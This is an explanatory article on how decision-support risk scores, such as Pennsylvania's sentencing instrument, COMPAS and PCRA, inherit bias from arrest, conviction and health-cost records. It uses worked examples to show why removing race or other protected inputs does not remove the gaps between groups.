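# Bias inherited from historical training data in decision-support systems, and whether removing protected inputs removes it

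## Background: risk scores, training data and protected attributes

A decision-support system is software that gives a score or recommendation to a person, who then makes the decision. Banks use these systems to screen loan applications, and tax and welfare agencies use them to choose files for inspection. In criminal justice, they usually produce a risk score, which estimates how likely someone is to reoffend or miss a court date. According to *AI and the Assessment of Risk in Bail, Sentencing and Recidivism* (D'Andrea and Christian, 2025), a paper for the Law Commission of Ontario, officials may consult a risk score when deciding bail, sentences, prison security levels and parole. Well-known examples are COMPAS and OxRec. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) describes the use of COMPAS, a commercial product, in setting bail in Florida. Dutch probation officers fill in OxRec,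 according to the Algorithm Register's entry *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*.

Developers build most of these scores from records of past cases. They take a large group of people whose later history they know, identify the facts that correlated with a new arrest or conviction, and assign points to those facts. If police searched one group more often, or courts convicted its members more readily, the records contain that inequality and the score may repeat it. The usual precaution is to leave race out of the calculation.

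### One score, from court records to the courtroom

Pennsylvania publishes the rules for its Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which makes the score a convenient example. A 2010 law ordered the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing to adopt such a tool. The commission says it published five proposals between 2015 and 2019, and that the tool took effect on July 1, 2020.

An input is a piece of information about a person that the model uses to compute a score. The Pennsylvania Code's *Section 305.1* lists seven: age, gender, number of earlier convictions, types of offence in those convictions, type of current offence, whether there are several current convictions, and any juvenile court finding against the person. The software takes all of these from court and commission databases, without interviewing the defendant. Other tools begin with a questionnaire. Ohio's version for people on probation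 has 35 items and requires an interview of 45 to 60 minutes, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Ohio Risk Assessment System* profile. It covers work, family, friends and attitudes as well as criminal history.

The label is the recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict. Pennsylvania's label is a re-arrest in the state, within three years of release or of a community sentence, for a felony or misdemeanour that leads to a conviction. Crimes in other states and breaches of probation rules do not count. Ohio's developers, Latessa, Lemke and colleagues, instead used any new arrest within about a year, partly because convictions take longer than that (*The Creation and Validation of the Ohio Risk Assessment System (ORAS)*). Both labels depend on official records, so a person who offends without being detected is recorded as not having reoffended. For this reason, analysts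 at the British Ministry of Justice use the term "proven reoffending", which *Revalidation* (Craik, Han and colleagues, 2024) defines as a conviction.

Training comes next. The Pennsylvania commission studied 131,055 people whom the state's courts had sentenced between 2004 and 2006, a period early enough to give everyone a three-year follow-up. As the Pennsylvania Code's *Section 305.2* sets out, it used logistic regression, a standard method that converts a weighted sum of inputs into a probability:

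p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x is an input and each w is its weight. The computer searches for the weights that make the predicted probabilities fit the labels best. If people with an earlier burglary conviction came back to court more often than otherwise similar people, the weight on burglary rises, regardless of why they came back more often. A weight of 0.7 roughly doubles the predicted odds of coming back.

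Agencies usually replace such weights with whole-number points that a clerk could add up. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *Male Risk Item Scoring* form, used in prisons rather than courts, gives 35 points to a man under 26 and none to a man over 60. Ohio's method is cruder, with most items counting one point if present and zero if absent.

*The New Science of Sentencing* (The Marshall Project, 2015) works through one man's score on an early draft of Pennsylvania's sentencing risk tool. He was 58, lived in Philadelphia and had gone to jail for drunk driving. He got four points for past arrests, one for being male and one for living in an urban county, for a total of 6 out of a possible 13. The chart for the judge would have shown that 49% of people with his profile reoffended. The state's sentencing commission later replaced arrests with convictions, dropped the county question and excluded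 cases where drunk driving is the most serious offence.

In the final version, a total below 5 is low risk, 5 to 11 is typical and 12 or more is high. About 18% of people fall in the low category, 78% in the middle and 4% in the high one. Officials choose these cut-offs, and their choice changes how many people are rated high risk. The commission first set the high-risk line at 10, one standard deviation above the average score, which put about 16% of people in the high category. Students at Carnegie Mellon University who reviewed the draft thought too many of the high-risk predictions were wrong and recommended 12. In its *Proposed Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument* (2019), the commission objected that choosing a line by weighing one kind of error against another was political and unsystematic, but it moved the line to 12. In an example from the State of Oregon, software estimates a person's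 chance of a new felony conviction at 39%, and whether that counts as low, medium or high depends on cut-offs set by an association of community corrections directors.

Pennsylvania judges never see a defendant's risk score. Under *Section 305.5* of the Pennsylvania Code, the sentencing form for a low-risk or high-risk defendant carries the note "Additional Information Recommended", without specifying which risk level applies. The form for a typical-risk defendant has no such note. When the note appears, the judge can order a fuller report and must consider that information if it arrives. This arrangement came from the state bar association, whose delegates had voted unanimously against the tool and argued that a number would prejudice defendants.

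Most systems show the decision-maker more than a single score. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many US courts use before trial, produces two scores from 1 to 6 and a flag for possible violence, and a local table matches these to release conditions. The PSA does not replace the judge's discretion, according to *How the PSA Works* by APPR, the project that supports the tool. In England and Wales, risk estimates feed into the pre-sentence reports that probation staff prepare. *Pre-Sentence Reports* (Robinson and Wolcke, 2025) counts 99,009 of these in 2024. The court can follow or reject a report's proposal.

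### Terms for describing a score

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, ethnicity, sex or gender, whose use in decisions is restricted by law or policy. Income is also relevant, though many legal systems do not protect it. Exclusion, which researchers call "fairness through unawareness", means leaving a protected attribute out of a model's inputs. Pennsylvania's 18-point risk scale adds 1 point for being male but excludes race, so race contributes no points directly.

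A proxy is an input, or a combination of inputs, that carries information about a protected attribute. For example, if 60% of the people sentenced in one county are Black, compared with 6% in another, then county carries a good deal of information about race. The Marshall Project pointed out that risk questionnaires never ask about race or income, but that a man without a high school diploma is more likely than the average American to be poor and to be Black or Hispanic.

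The remaining terms describe how a score behaves, and the counts below illustrate them. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing published these counts in 2019 for 45,852 people. It divided them by predicted risk into two nearly equal groups rather than the three categories above.

| Prediction | No recorded reoffence | Recorded reoffence | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower risk | 19,431 | 3,507 | 22,938 |
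| Higher risk | 10,967 | 11,947 | 22,914 |
| Total | 30,398 | 15,454 | 45,852 |

The base rate is the share of a group with the recorded outcome. Here it is 34% overall (15,454 of 45,852), 35% for men and 26% for women. The selection rate is the share of a group that the system flags or scores above a threshold. Here it is 50% (22,914 of 45,852).

The false positive rate is the share of people with no recorded reoffence who were flagged, which is 10,967 out of 30,398, or 36%. It is easy to confuse with the share of flagged people who had no recorded reoffence, which is 10,967 out of 22,914, or 48%. The Carnegie Mellon students relied on the 48%, while the commission wanted both figures considered. To interpret a claim that a score is "wrong" about some percentage of people, readers need to know which group the percentage is a share of.

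A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the recorded outcome equally often, whatever their group. If 40 of every 100 men with a score of 8 reoffend but only 25 of every 100 women with that score do, the score is not calibrated by sex at that point, and it overstates women's risk relative to men's. Craik and colleagues use "calibration" for a related check, whether the average predicted rate matches the actual rate. A tool can pass that check for the whole population and still fail it for groups within the population, because an overestimate for one group can cancel an underestimate for another.

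AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If a model that predicts reoffending has an AUC of 0.70, it gives the person who reoffended the higher score in 70 of 100 such pairs. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC measures only ranking, so halving a model's accurate probabilities would make every prediction too low without changing its AUC.

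### Three meanings of "bias"

People who disagree about whether a score is biased often have different faults in mind, and the faults need different remedies.

Historical records can misstate what people did. Suppose two neighbourhoods have 100 people each, and 20 people in each commit the same minor offence. Police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, and arrest 10 people there and 5 in the other. The records show arrest rates of 10% and 5%, although people offended at the same rate in both, and a model trained on them will treat living in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood as a sign of risk. This is label bias, an error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups. Inputs can contain the same error, because most risk scores rely mainly on earlier arrests and convictions. The error can also grow through a feedback loop. If high scores lead probation officers to watch some people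 more closely, the officers will detect more of their offences, and those offences enter the data for the next version of the model. Checking the model against the same records will not expose the problem, because the predictions and the records are wrong in the same direction.

A model can also make more mistakes about one group than another even when every record is correct. Men made up 80% of the people in Pennsylvania's data. If the facts that predict reoffending differ between the sexes, weights fitted to the whole sample will mostly suit men, and the false positive rate might be, for example, 20% for men and 35% for women. An analyst can measure this gap directly if the records are accurate and show each person's group.

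The hardest case is a model that accurately reflects unequal circumstances. Suppose one group has less access to work and stable housing and that, for this reason, 30% of its members reoffend, against 20% of another group. A flawless predictor would flag 30% of the first group and 20% of the second. Engineers would have no error to fix, so legislators and courts would have to decide what they may do with such a prediction. Using a high score to offer help with housing is very different from using it to lengthen a sentence. Eric Holder, then US Attorney General, raised a similar concern in a 2014 speech quoted by The Marshall Project. He warned that sentencing people on the basis of education, socioeconomic background or neighbourhood could make unjust disparities worse, an objection that holds even if those factors predict well.

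Real data usually mix all of these. A higher rate of recorded reoffending in one group may result partly from policing and partly from poverty, and the records alone are not enough to determine how much each contributes.

### Discrimination law, and why agencies leave race out

Many legal systems distinguish direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating people differently because of a protected attribute, for example by adding a point to a risk score for being Black. Indirect discrimination is applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Pennsylvania's abandoned question about urban counties could have been an example. It applied to everyone, but residents of the state's urban areas are far more likely to be Black, so its lawfulness under such a test would depend on whether the gain in prediction justified the disadvantage.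 The nearest US terms, disparate treatment and disparate impact, correspond only loosely. Disparate-impact claims rest on particular statutes, such as those on employment, and under the US Constitution an unequal effect alone does not make a government rule unlawful.

Legal caution is the most obvious reason to exclude protected attributes from a risk score. Using race as an input can lead to a claim of direct discrimination, and removing it takes away the clearest ground for that claim. Removing it does not prevent a claim of indirect discrimination, which concerns the score's effects.

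Public trust is another reason to leave out protected attributes. At Pennsylvania's hearings, witnesses repeatedly said they distrusted the tool because unequal treatment throughout the justice system had shaped its data. According to the Pennsylvania Code, the commission left out race, and it also left out county because many commentators regarded county as a proxy for race. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which funded the Public Safety Assessment, gave a similar assurance when it published the formula, saying that the tool did not rely on race, ethnicity or geography (*Public Safety Assessment*, 2016). Much of the appeal of such a promise is that anyone can verify it by reading the list of inputs.

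Agencies also want to treat like cases alike, and a formula that cannot take race into account seems to guarantee that two defendants of the same age with the same record get the same score. D'Andrea and Christian call it simplistic to hope that algorithms would treat similar cases similarly, citing biased historical data and the danger that a tool will use race or postal code as a proxy for reoffending. If police arrest only one of two people for the same conduct, their records will differ, and a formula that compares records will treat them as different cases.

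Not every agency excludes every protected attribute, and excluding one can hurt the people the exclusion was meant to protect. Pennsylvania kept gender as an input despite constitutional objections at its hearings. Women in its data reoffended less often than men, and the commission calculated that, with the high-risk cutoff still at 10 points, removing gender would have raised the share of women classified as high-risk from 7.9% to 14.0% and left men's results unchanged.

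When an agency removes race, ethnicity or income from a score, it can be certain only that the model no longer receives that column of data. The following sections examine how much of the inequality in past decisions this removes, how the agency can find out what remains, and what it should then change.

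## Checking what arrest and conviction records measure

Leaving race out of a model's inputs does not change its label, so anyone who builds or buys a risk score needs to know what the label records. If the label is re-arrest, "no" can mean that the person committed no offence, that nobody reported their offence, or that the police never identified them as the offender.

### From an offence to a label

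To trace a label, list everyone who had to act before the entry could appear in the database, and ask how much choice each of them had. For criminal records, the list looks roughly like this:

| Step | Who decides | How groups can come to differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offence | The person | Poverty or lack of work can raise actual offending, which is a real difference and not a recording error |
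| Report | Victim or witness | People who distrust the police may not call them |
| Police presence | Police managers | Patrols detect offences in one area that go unseen in another |
| Arrest | Officer | An officer may warn one person and arrest another for the same conduct |
| Charge | Prosecutor | A prosecutor may drop one case and pursue a similar one |
| Conviction | Court | A court may convict one group more readily on similar evidence |
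| Sentence | Judge and legislature | Mandatory minimum sentences may fall mainly on offences for which police arrest one group |

Many offenses are missing from the records after the second step because they are never reported to the police. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites a US survey estimate that victims reported only about two in five violent incidents to the police in 2019. Reporting also varies by type of crime and is generally more common when the victim is Black.

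Police presence affects arrest records most for offences that have no victim to report them. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, describe two attempts to measure this effect. In Seattle, researchers used surveys and street observation to estimate who was delivering drugs, and found that the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. Another team estimated speeding from mobile phone movement and found that drivers' chances of a ticket differed between neighbourhoods even after accounting for the amount of speeding. Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) note in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* that extra police also make an area's crime more visible, which can seem to justify sending still more police.

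An agency can choose a label from a later stage of the criminal process. Pennsylvania's label counts only arrests that lead to a conviction, which filters out arrests that prosecutors or courts found baseless. But the label also reflects any inequality in charging and convicting, and it still misses every offence that the police missed.

Some outcomes depend less on policing than arrests and convictions do. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, recommends placing more confidence in studies that predict missed court dates or breaches of parole conditions. Missed court dates are a good choice because the court itself sees who is absent. Breaches of supervision are more doubtful, and Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, regard an outcome that includes them as potentially the most biased available. Probation officers know each person's risk score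 and decide how closely to watch that person and what to report. The objection seems right wherever the officer who records the breach has also seen the score.

### Equal conduct, unequal records

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and 200 people in each group reoffend. Police record 30% of the reoffending in group A and 60% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
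| People who reoffend | 200 (20%) | 200 (20%) |
| Recorded as reoffending | 60 (6%) | 120 (12%) |
| Reoffended without a record | 140 | 80 |

A model that fits these records accurately will rate group B twice as risky as group A, although the two groups behaved identically. If a probation service could closely supervise only half of the 2,000 people and chose those with the highest scores, it would choose everyone in group B.

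The model would still be perfectly calibrated against the records, which show the same 6% and 12%. More data would not help, because even with ten million people in each group, the model would estimate the same wrong rates more precisely.

The error also makes a clean record better evidence of good conduct in group B, which police watch more closely, than in group A. Of the 940 people in group A with no recorded reoffence, 140 (15%) did reoffend, compared with 80 of 880 (9%) in group B.

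### Old records return as inputs

Suppose the agency deletes the group column. Suppose also that 200 people in each group had offended in an earlier period, and that police recorded those offences at the same unequal rates. Then 60 people in group A and 120 in group B have a prior arrest. A score that adds points for a prior arrest will add them for twice as many people in group B as in group A, even without the group column.

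Real tools rely heavily on criminal justice records. In *Beyond the Algorithm*, Picard, Watkins and colleagues built a research score for about 175,000 people whom New York City police arrested in 2015. They left out race and used nine inputs. Two were age and gender, and the other seven came from justice system records: prior convictions, prior jail or prison sentences, prior missed court dates, probation status, other open cases, and the type and severity of the current charge. Within two years, police re-arrested 43% of the Black defendants, 34% of the Hispanic defendants and 26% of the white defendants. Picard and colleagues attribute longer criminal histories among people of colour to some mix of historical inequality, heavier policing and biased decisions, but add that a difference in histories does not by itself prove bias.

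The federal probation tool that Skeem and Lowenkamp studied, the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), gives up to 9 of its 18 points for criminal history. Someone with seven or more prior arrests gets 3 points, compared with 0 for someone with none. Youth, breaches of earlier supervision and trouble in prison also add points in this category. Age at first arrest, another common risk factor, has the further drawback that a person can never change it. If one officer arrests a 14-year-old and another sends a similar child home, the two children may have different scores for decades.

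The errors in inputs and labels reinforce each other. If police watch the same neighbourhood year after year, its residents are more likely to have old arrests and to get new ones. Old arrests will then predict new arrests well, and the model will give them a large weight, even if part of the connection comes from continued police attention.

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) isolates this mechanism in a simplified model. Two groups have the same rate of violence, and a tool flags anyone who has accumulated enough markers, such as arrests, missed court dates and pending charges. People who go on to commit violence have the same pattern of markers in both groups. Heavier surveillance of one group can still produce more false alarms in that group and lower the maximum share of its flagged people who are flagged correctly. The model treats markers as independent, which real arrests and charges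 are not, so it shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) reports that evaluators declare many British re-arrest tools objective because two people of the same age and gender with the same arrest record get the same prediction. That test assumes that the same record reflects the same behaviour, so it does not show that the tools treat people who behaved the same way equally. The paper also discusses adding police intelligence to arrest data, as one prison tool does, and warns that biased intelligence would compound the problem.

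Giving a model extra information, such as how heavily police patrol each person's neighbourhood, can worsen the error it is meant to correct, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain. Take two people with three prior arrests each. If police detect 30% of offences in one neighbourhood and 60% in the other, three arrests suggest roughly ten offences in the first and five in the second. The person from the more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably offended less, and is probably less likely to offend in future, but is more likely to be caught for any offence they commit. A model trained on arrests will therefore use the neighbourhood to raise that person's score, when it should use it to lower the score.

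Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a general rule for when to leave an input out of a model. If, among people who are alike on the model's other inputs, an additional input goes with more recorded outcomes but fewer true ones, or the reverse, a model trained on the records will predict the truth better without it. Nobody can observe the true outcomes, so the researchers took 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county and simulated future offending under a range of assumptions. Leaving out location gave better predictions when residents of heavily policed areas were assumed to offend less than other people of the same age and record. Including it gave better predictions when those residents were assumed to offend sufficiently more. Arrest data alone could not show which assumption was true.

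### How closely arrests follow offending

Researchers who need a less distorted label often use arrests for violence, a choice Skeem and Lowenkamp argue for. Officers have wide discretion over drug use and public-order offences, but much less over a robbery or a serious assault with an injured victim. Independent sources also agree fairly well with the arrest figures. About 60% of robbery victims in US surveys described their attackers as Black, close to the share among people arrested for robbery, and racial differences in self-reported serious violence resemble those in official records. One drawback is that arrests for violence are rarer. In Skeem and Lowenkamp's data, 27% of people had a new arrest of some kind, but only 7% had one for violence.

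Fogliato and colleagues tested whether violent arrests deserve this trust. They used incident reports that police agencies in 16 US states sent to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. These reports describe crimes known to police, whether or not anyone was arrested, and include the offender's apparent race. The researchers kept incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White, which left about 3.5 million. They calculated how often these incidents led to an arrest.

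| Offence | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

Police were less likely to make an arrest when the offender was Black, the opposite of what many critics of risk scores would expect. Geography explains most of the gap. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a White one, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide arrest rate for Black offenders. Detroit had a similar effect on Michigan's figures.

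Fogliato and colleagues offer two possible reasons why arrests are rarer where more offenders are Black. Police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data contain too little information about investigations and cooperation to distinguish between these explanations. Agencies may also differ in how they record incidents.

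Given the Tennessee figures, a statewide model trained on re-arrests for assault would tend to underestimate reoffending in Memphis, where 89% of the recorded offenders were Black. A model trained on drug arrests in a city like Seattle could overestimate Black residents' risk of reoffending. The direction of label bias depends on the offence and the place, so anyone building a score has to check it in the records they use. Because the arrest rate for rape is low, a general re-arrest score will also tend to underestimate how often people who commit sexual offences reoffend.

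An agency would also struggle to correct for the bias by subtracting a single number. When Fogliato and colleagues adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the estimated effect of the offender's race varied with the sample. Being White was generally associated with a higher chance of arrest when the victim was White, but the association was weaker or reversed when the victim was Black.

These results are compatible with the victim surveys, which suggest that, on average, the racial make-up of people arrested for violence resembles that of the people who commit it. The chance of arrest could still vary greatly between cities and offences. The surveys also include incidents that victims never reported to the police, which the FBI data omit. Since most violence occurs within racial groups, more frequent reporting by Black victims could offset a lower arrest rate per report. The FBI data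 have other weaknesses: some agencies submitted only part of their crime data, victims sometimes misdescribed offenders, and most Hispanic people appear as White.

*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) uses the COMPAS data to compare Black and white people who are otherwise similar, and estimates that their recorded reoffending differs by 12.42% to 19.01%, depending on the method. The paper treats this as a strong indication, though not conclusive proof, of racial bias in arrests, because earlier studies found arrest bias of a similar size. The estimate could overstate the bias, because people who look similar in a court database may still differ in work or housing, and some of the gap could reflect actual conduct. It could also understate the bias if police had already recorded one group's earlier offences more fully, because comparing people with equal records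 would then hide part of it.

### How much of a score gap comes from criminal history

Skeem and Lowenkamp measured how much criminal history contributes to racial differences in scores on the PCRA, a risk assessment tool used for people on federal supervision in the United States. Among people with a PCRA score, they matched each Black person with a White person of the same age, sex and type of offence, 33,074 people in total. Although race is not an input to the PCRA, Black people averaged 7.37 points and White people 6.23, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

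Criminal history accounted for 66% of the difference, and education and employment for another 28%. Substance abuse, attitudes and social networks contributed very little. Without the matching, the difference was larger, at 1.9 points, and criminal history accounted for 73% of it.

They then asked whether criminal history is a "proxy" for race, as the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt has argued. They used a narrower definition than this reference does, under which criminal history would be a proxy only if race were the real predictor and criminal history predicted new arrests merely because it correlates with race. They found instead that criminal history was the stronger predictor, with a correlation of 0.21 with a later violent arrest, compared with 0.05 for race. They concluded that criminal history is a "mediator", meaning that it lies on the path between race and later arrest, and calculated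 that it accounted for 76% of the connection. Criminal history is still a proxy under the broader definition, because it correlates with race.

Skeem and Lowenkamp also reject, for several reasons, the objection that their results are just biased old records predicting biased new ones. Criminal history predicted violent arrest about equally well in both groups. The tool's other inputs, such as employment, improved predictions beyond criminal history alone. Similar tools have also predicted both self-reported offending and official arrests.

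The evidence from self-reports is the most persuasive of these because it does not depend on the police. It shows that such scores track real behaviour to some degree, but not that they do so equally well for Black and White people. The other arguments use arrests as the outcome, so they cannot rule out label bias. In the example of groups A and B, the model also matched the records in both groups. The evidence from mediation is ambiguous for the same reason. If police recorded one group's offences more fully both before and after the assessment, criminal history would again appear to account for much of the link between race and re-arrest.

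The way a tool counts criminal history affects the gap between Black and White people's scores. The two groups differed by 0.41 standard deviations on the PCRA's item for prior arrests. In four jurisdictions' sentencing guidelines, the average difference in criminal history scores was 0.24. An earlier analysis of 21 studies found a difference of only 0.06 on another scale, which also predicted reoffending well. These figures come from different populations, so some of the variation may not be due to the scales. Developers still have reason to compare several ways of counting before choosing one.

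### When biased decisions produce a lenient model

Bias can affect who gets into the records, as well as what is recorded about them. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, analyse a police force that stops pedestrians and decides whom to search for contraband. Officers see things that are not entered in the database, such as nervous behaviour. They search a White pedestrian if they estimate the chance of finding contraband to be at least c, and a Black pedestrian if it is at least c − τ. A larger τ means the officers are more biased.

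A small example shows what follows. Take 100 White and 100 Black pedestrians who look identical in the database. In each group, 20 people act nervously, and half of them carry contraband. The other 80 are calm, and 5% of them carry it. The true rate is therefore 14% in both groups. Officers search only the nervous White pedestrians, but they search every Black pedestrian. A developer could train a model on the resulting data in several ways:

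| What the model learns to predict | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether officers search the person | 20% | 100% |
| Whether officers find contraband, counting unsearched people as 0 | 10% | 14% |
| Whether a searched person has contraband | 50% | 14% |

In the first row the label is the biased decision itself, and the model copies it. In the second row the model also inherits the bias, because White people whom nobody searched count as innocent. In the last row the bias reverses. The model overestimates the risk of White pedestrians in general because those searched were unusually suspicious, while it gets the risk of Black pedestrians right because those searched were a cross-section. Rambachan and Roth prove that in this last case, under their assumptions, more bias against Black pedestrians in the searches either lowers their predicted risk or leaves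 it unchanged.

They call this "bias reversal" and show that it can also occur in hiring. If a prejudiced manager hires Black applicants only when they are exceptional, a model trained on employees' performance will associate being Black with exceptional performance.

Removing race can undo the reversal. In the example, nothing else in the database distinguishes the two groups, so the model has to pool all 120 searches. Officers found contraband in 24 of them, so the model predicts a 20% chance of finding contraband for everyone. This raises the prediction for Black pedestrians from 14% and lowers the prediction for White pedestrians from 50%. If other inputs reveal race perfectly, the reversal remains after race is removed. If they reveal it only partly, the reversal may or may not remain.

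To illustrate the theory, Rambachan and Roth used records of New York City's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which cover more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches. They kept only the stops that led to a search, so they knew every result. They then hid some of those results, as if officers had not searched those people, and varied how strongly this simulated choice of whom to search was biased against African Americans. They treated the officers' stated reasons for each stop as the information missing from the database. As the simulated bias grew, the model placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half when it predicted contraband among searched people. It placed more of them there when it predicted the search itself, or when it predicted contraband and unsearched people counted as carrying none.

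The experiment used real searches but simulated bias, so it does not measure how biased New York's officers were. The theory also assumes that a search reveals the truth, so it does not cover officers who plant evidence or ignore what they find.

Most reoffending labels resemble the second row of the table, because people whom police never investigate are recorded as not having reoffended. Bias in whom police investigate will therefore tend to pass into the score. Reversal is more plausible for bail, where courts can observe missed court dates only among the people they release. A developer can tell which case applies by checking whether the database records a 0 or no outcome for people the decision-maker did not select.

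### A label that researchers could check

Nobody has a complete list of the crimes a group of people committed, so the size of label bias in criminal justice remains uncertain. Hospitals have better information, which Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* to measure label bias in a commercial system that US health organisations use to find patients who need extra care. The system's inputs were insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs. They specifically excluded race, according to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides on the study.

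The label was the cost of a patient's care in the following year. Cost is easy to obtain from insurance data, and sick people tend to cost more. But Black patients had less access to care, so hospitals and insurers spent less on them than on equally sick White patients, and the model learned to predict that lower spending.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital with their diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. The hospital automatically considered patients for its care programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Correcting the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

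Cost is a poor measure of how much care people need, but average spending would not have revealed the problem. Black patients' care cost more per year than White patients' in the sample ($8,442 compared with $7,540), but Black patients were also much sicker, averaging 1.9 active chronic illnesses compared with 1.2. An ordinary accuracy test would not have helped either, since the system predicted costs about equally well for both groups. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validation would have cleared the model, because cost is a reliable measure of how much care people use.

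The obvious remedy is to train the model on a better label, such as the number of active chronic conditions. An agency may be able to compare possible labels without collecting the better one for everyone. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as labels for the same health problem. Its method could identify the least biased of the three from a sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race, which was 3% of the available data.

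If cost is the only label available, the choice of inputs can still make a difference. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic version of the hospital data that preserves its main patterns. One used 150 inputs, including race, age, sex and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model selected more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients, however many places the programme had. Besides race, it left out past spending, which reflects the same unequal access to care as the label.

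## Why the remaining inputs can stand in for a removed one

When a developer removes race from a model's inputs and refits the model, the weights on the other inputs change. Statisticians call this change omitted-variable bias. A short formula gives the size of the change and how much of a gap between groups will remain.

### How deleting an input changes the other weights

Take a model with one ordinary input and one protected attribute:

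y = a + bX + cG

Here y is the recorded outcome, such as re-arrest, and X is the ordinary input, such as the number of prior arrests. G is 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else. The weight b is the rise in y for each extra unit of X among people of the same group. The weight c is the difference in y between members of the two groups who have the same X. The constant a is the prediction when X and G are both zero.

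If X and G are related, X can be used to estimate G. The best straight-line estimate is e + dX, where the slope d is the change in the expected share of people with G = 1 for each extra unit of X. Without G, the fitted model is the one that results from putting this estimate in its place:

y = a + bX + c(e + dX) = (a + ce) + (b + cd)X

Removing group from the inputs changes the weight on X from b to b + cd. The extra term is zero only if c is zero, meaning the records show no difference between the groups once X is known, or if d is zero, meaning X is unrelated to group. Žliobaitė (2017) points out in *Fairness-aware machine learning* that collecting more data does not shrink this term. The formula is exact for linear models fitted by least squares. In logistic regression, the weight changes in a similar way but by a different amount.

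Žliobaitė illustrates the formula with an invented society that pays everyone 1,000 a month plus 100 for each year of education, but pays immigrants 500 less. In a sample of ten people, immigrants average 4 years of education and natives 6.6, and each extra year of education lowers the expected share of immigrants by 5.6 percentage points. If a data scientist leaves ethnicity out of the model, the weight on education rises from 100 to 100 + (−500 × −0.056) = 128, and base pay falls from 1,000 to 602. The new model underpays people with little schooling, who are mostly immigrants.

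Žliobaitė concludes that removing the attribute is likely to amplify discrimination, but the example supports a narrower claim. Natives earn on average 760 more than immigrants under the society's actual rule, and would earn 333 more under the model without ethnicity and 260 more under a rule that rewarded only education. Measured against the education-only rule, deleting ethnicity cut the average penalty on immigrants from 500 to 73. The deletion makes matters worse only by comparison with that rule. It also redistributes the penalty, since pay for a native with one year of education drops from 1,100 to 730.

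With one remaining input, the share of c that stays in the average gap equals the squared correlation between that input and group membership. In the salary data the correlation is −0.38, so about 15% of the 500, or roughly 73, remains.

Even when every label is correct, c can differ from zero because the inputs omit something that matters for the outcome. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) gives the example of female applicants who do more public service than male ones. If public service matters for the outcome but is missing from the inputs, other inputs that differ by gender will act as proxies for it. According to the paper, this problem is often indistinguishable from label bias in practice.

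### Two neighbourhoods

The earlier example had two groups, A and B, each with 1,000 people, 200 of whom reoffend. Suppose that 80% of group A live in a neighbourhood called North and 80% of group B live in one called South. The true rate of reoffending is 20% everywhere, so an accurate score would show no gap between the groups.

Suppose first that 20% of each group reoffends, and that police record 30% of reoffending by members of group A and 60% by members of group B, wherever they live. A model with group as an input scores members of A at 6% and members of B at 12%. If the developer deletes group, the model can use only neighbourhood. North has 800 people from group A and 200 from group B, with 48 + 24 = 72 recorded reoffenders, so everyone there scores 7.2%. South has 200 from group A and 800 from group B, with 12 + 96 = 108 recorded reoffenders, so everyone there scores 10.8%. The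 average score is then 7.92% in group A and 10.08% in group B, so deleting group reduces the gap from 6 points to 2.16.

The formula gives the same answer. Neighbourhood has no effect of its own, so b is 0, and c is 6 points. Group B makes up 80% of South and 20% of North, so d is 0.6. The weight on living in South rises from 0 to 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 points. Members of group B are 60 percentage points more likely to live there, so the groups' average predictions differ by 3.6 × 0.6 = 2.16 points.

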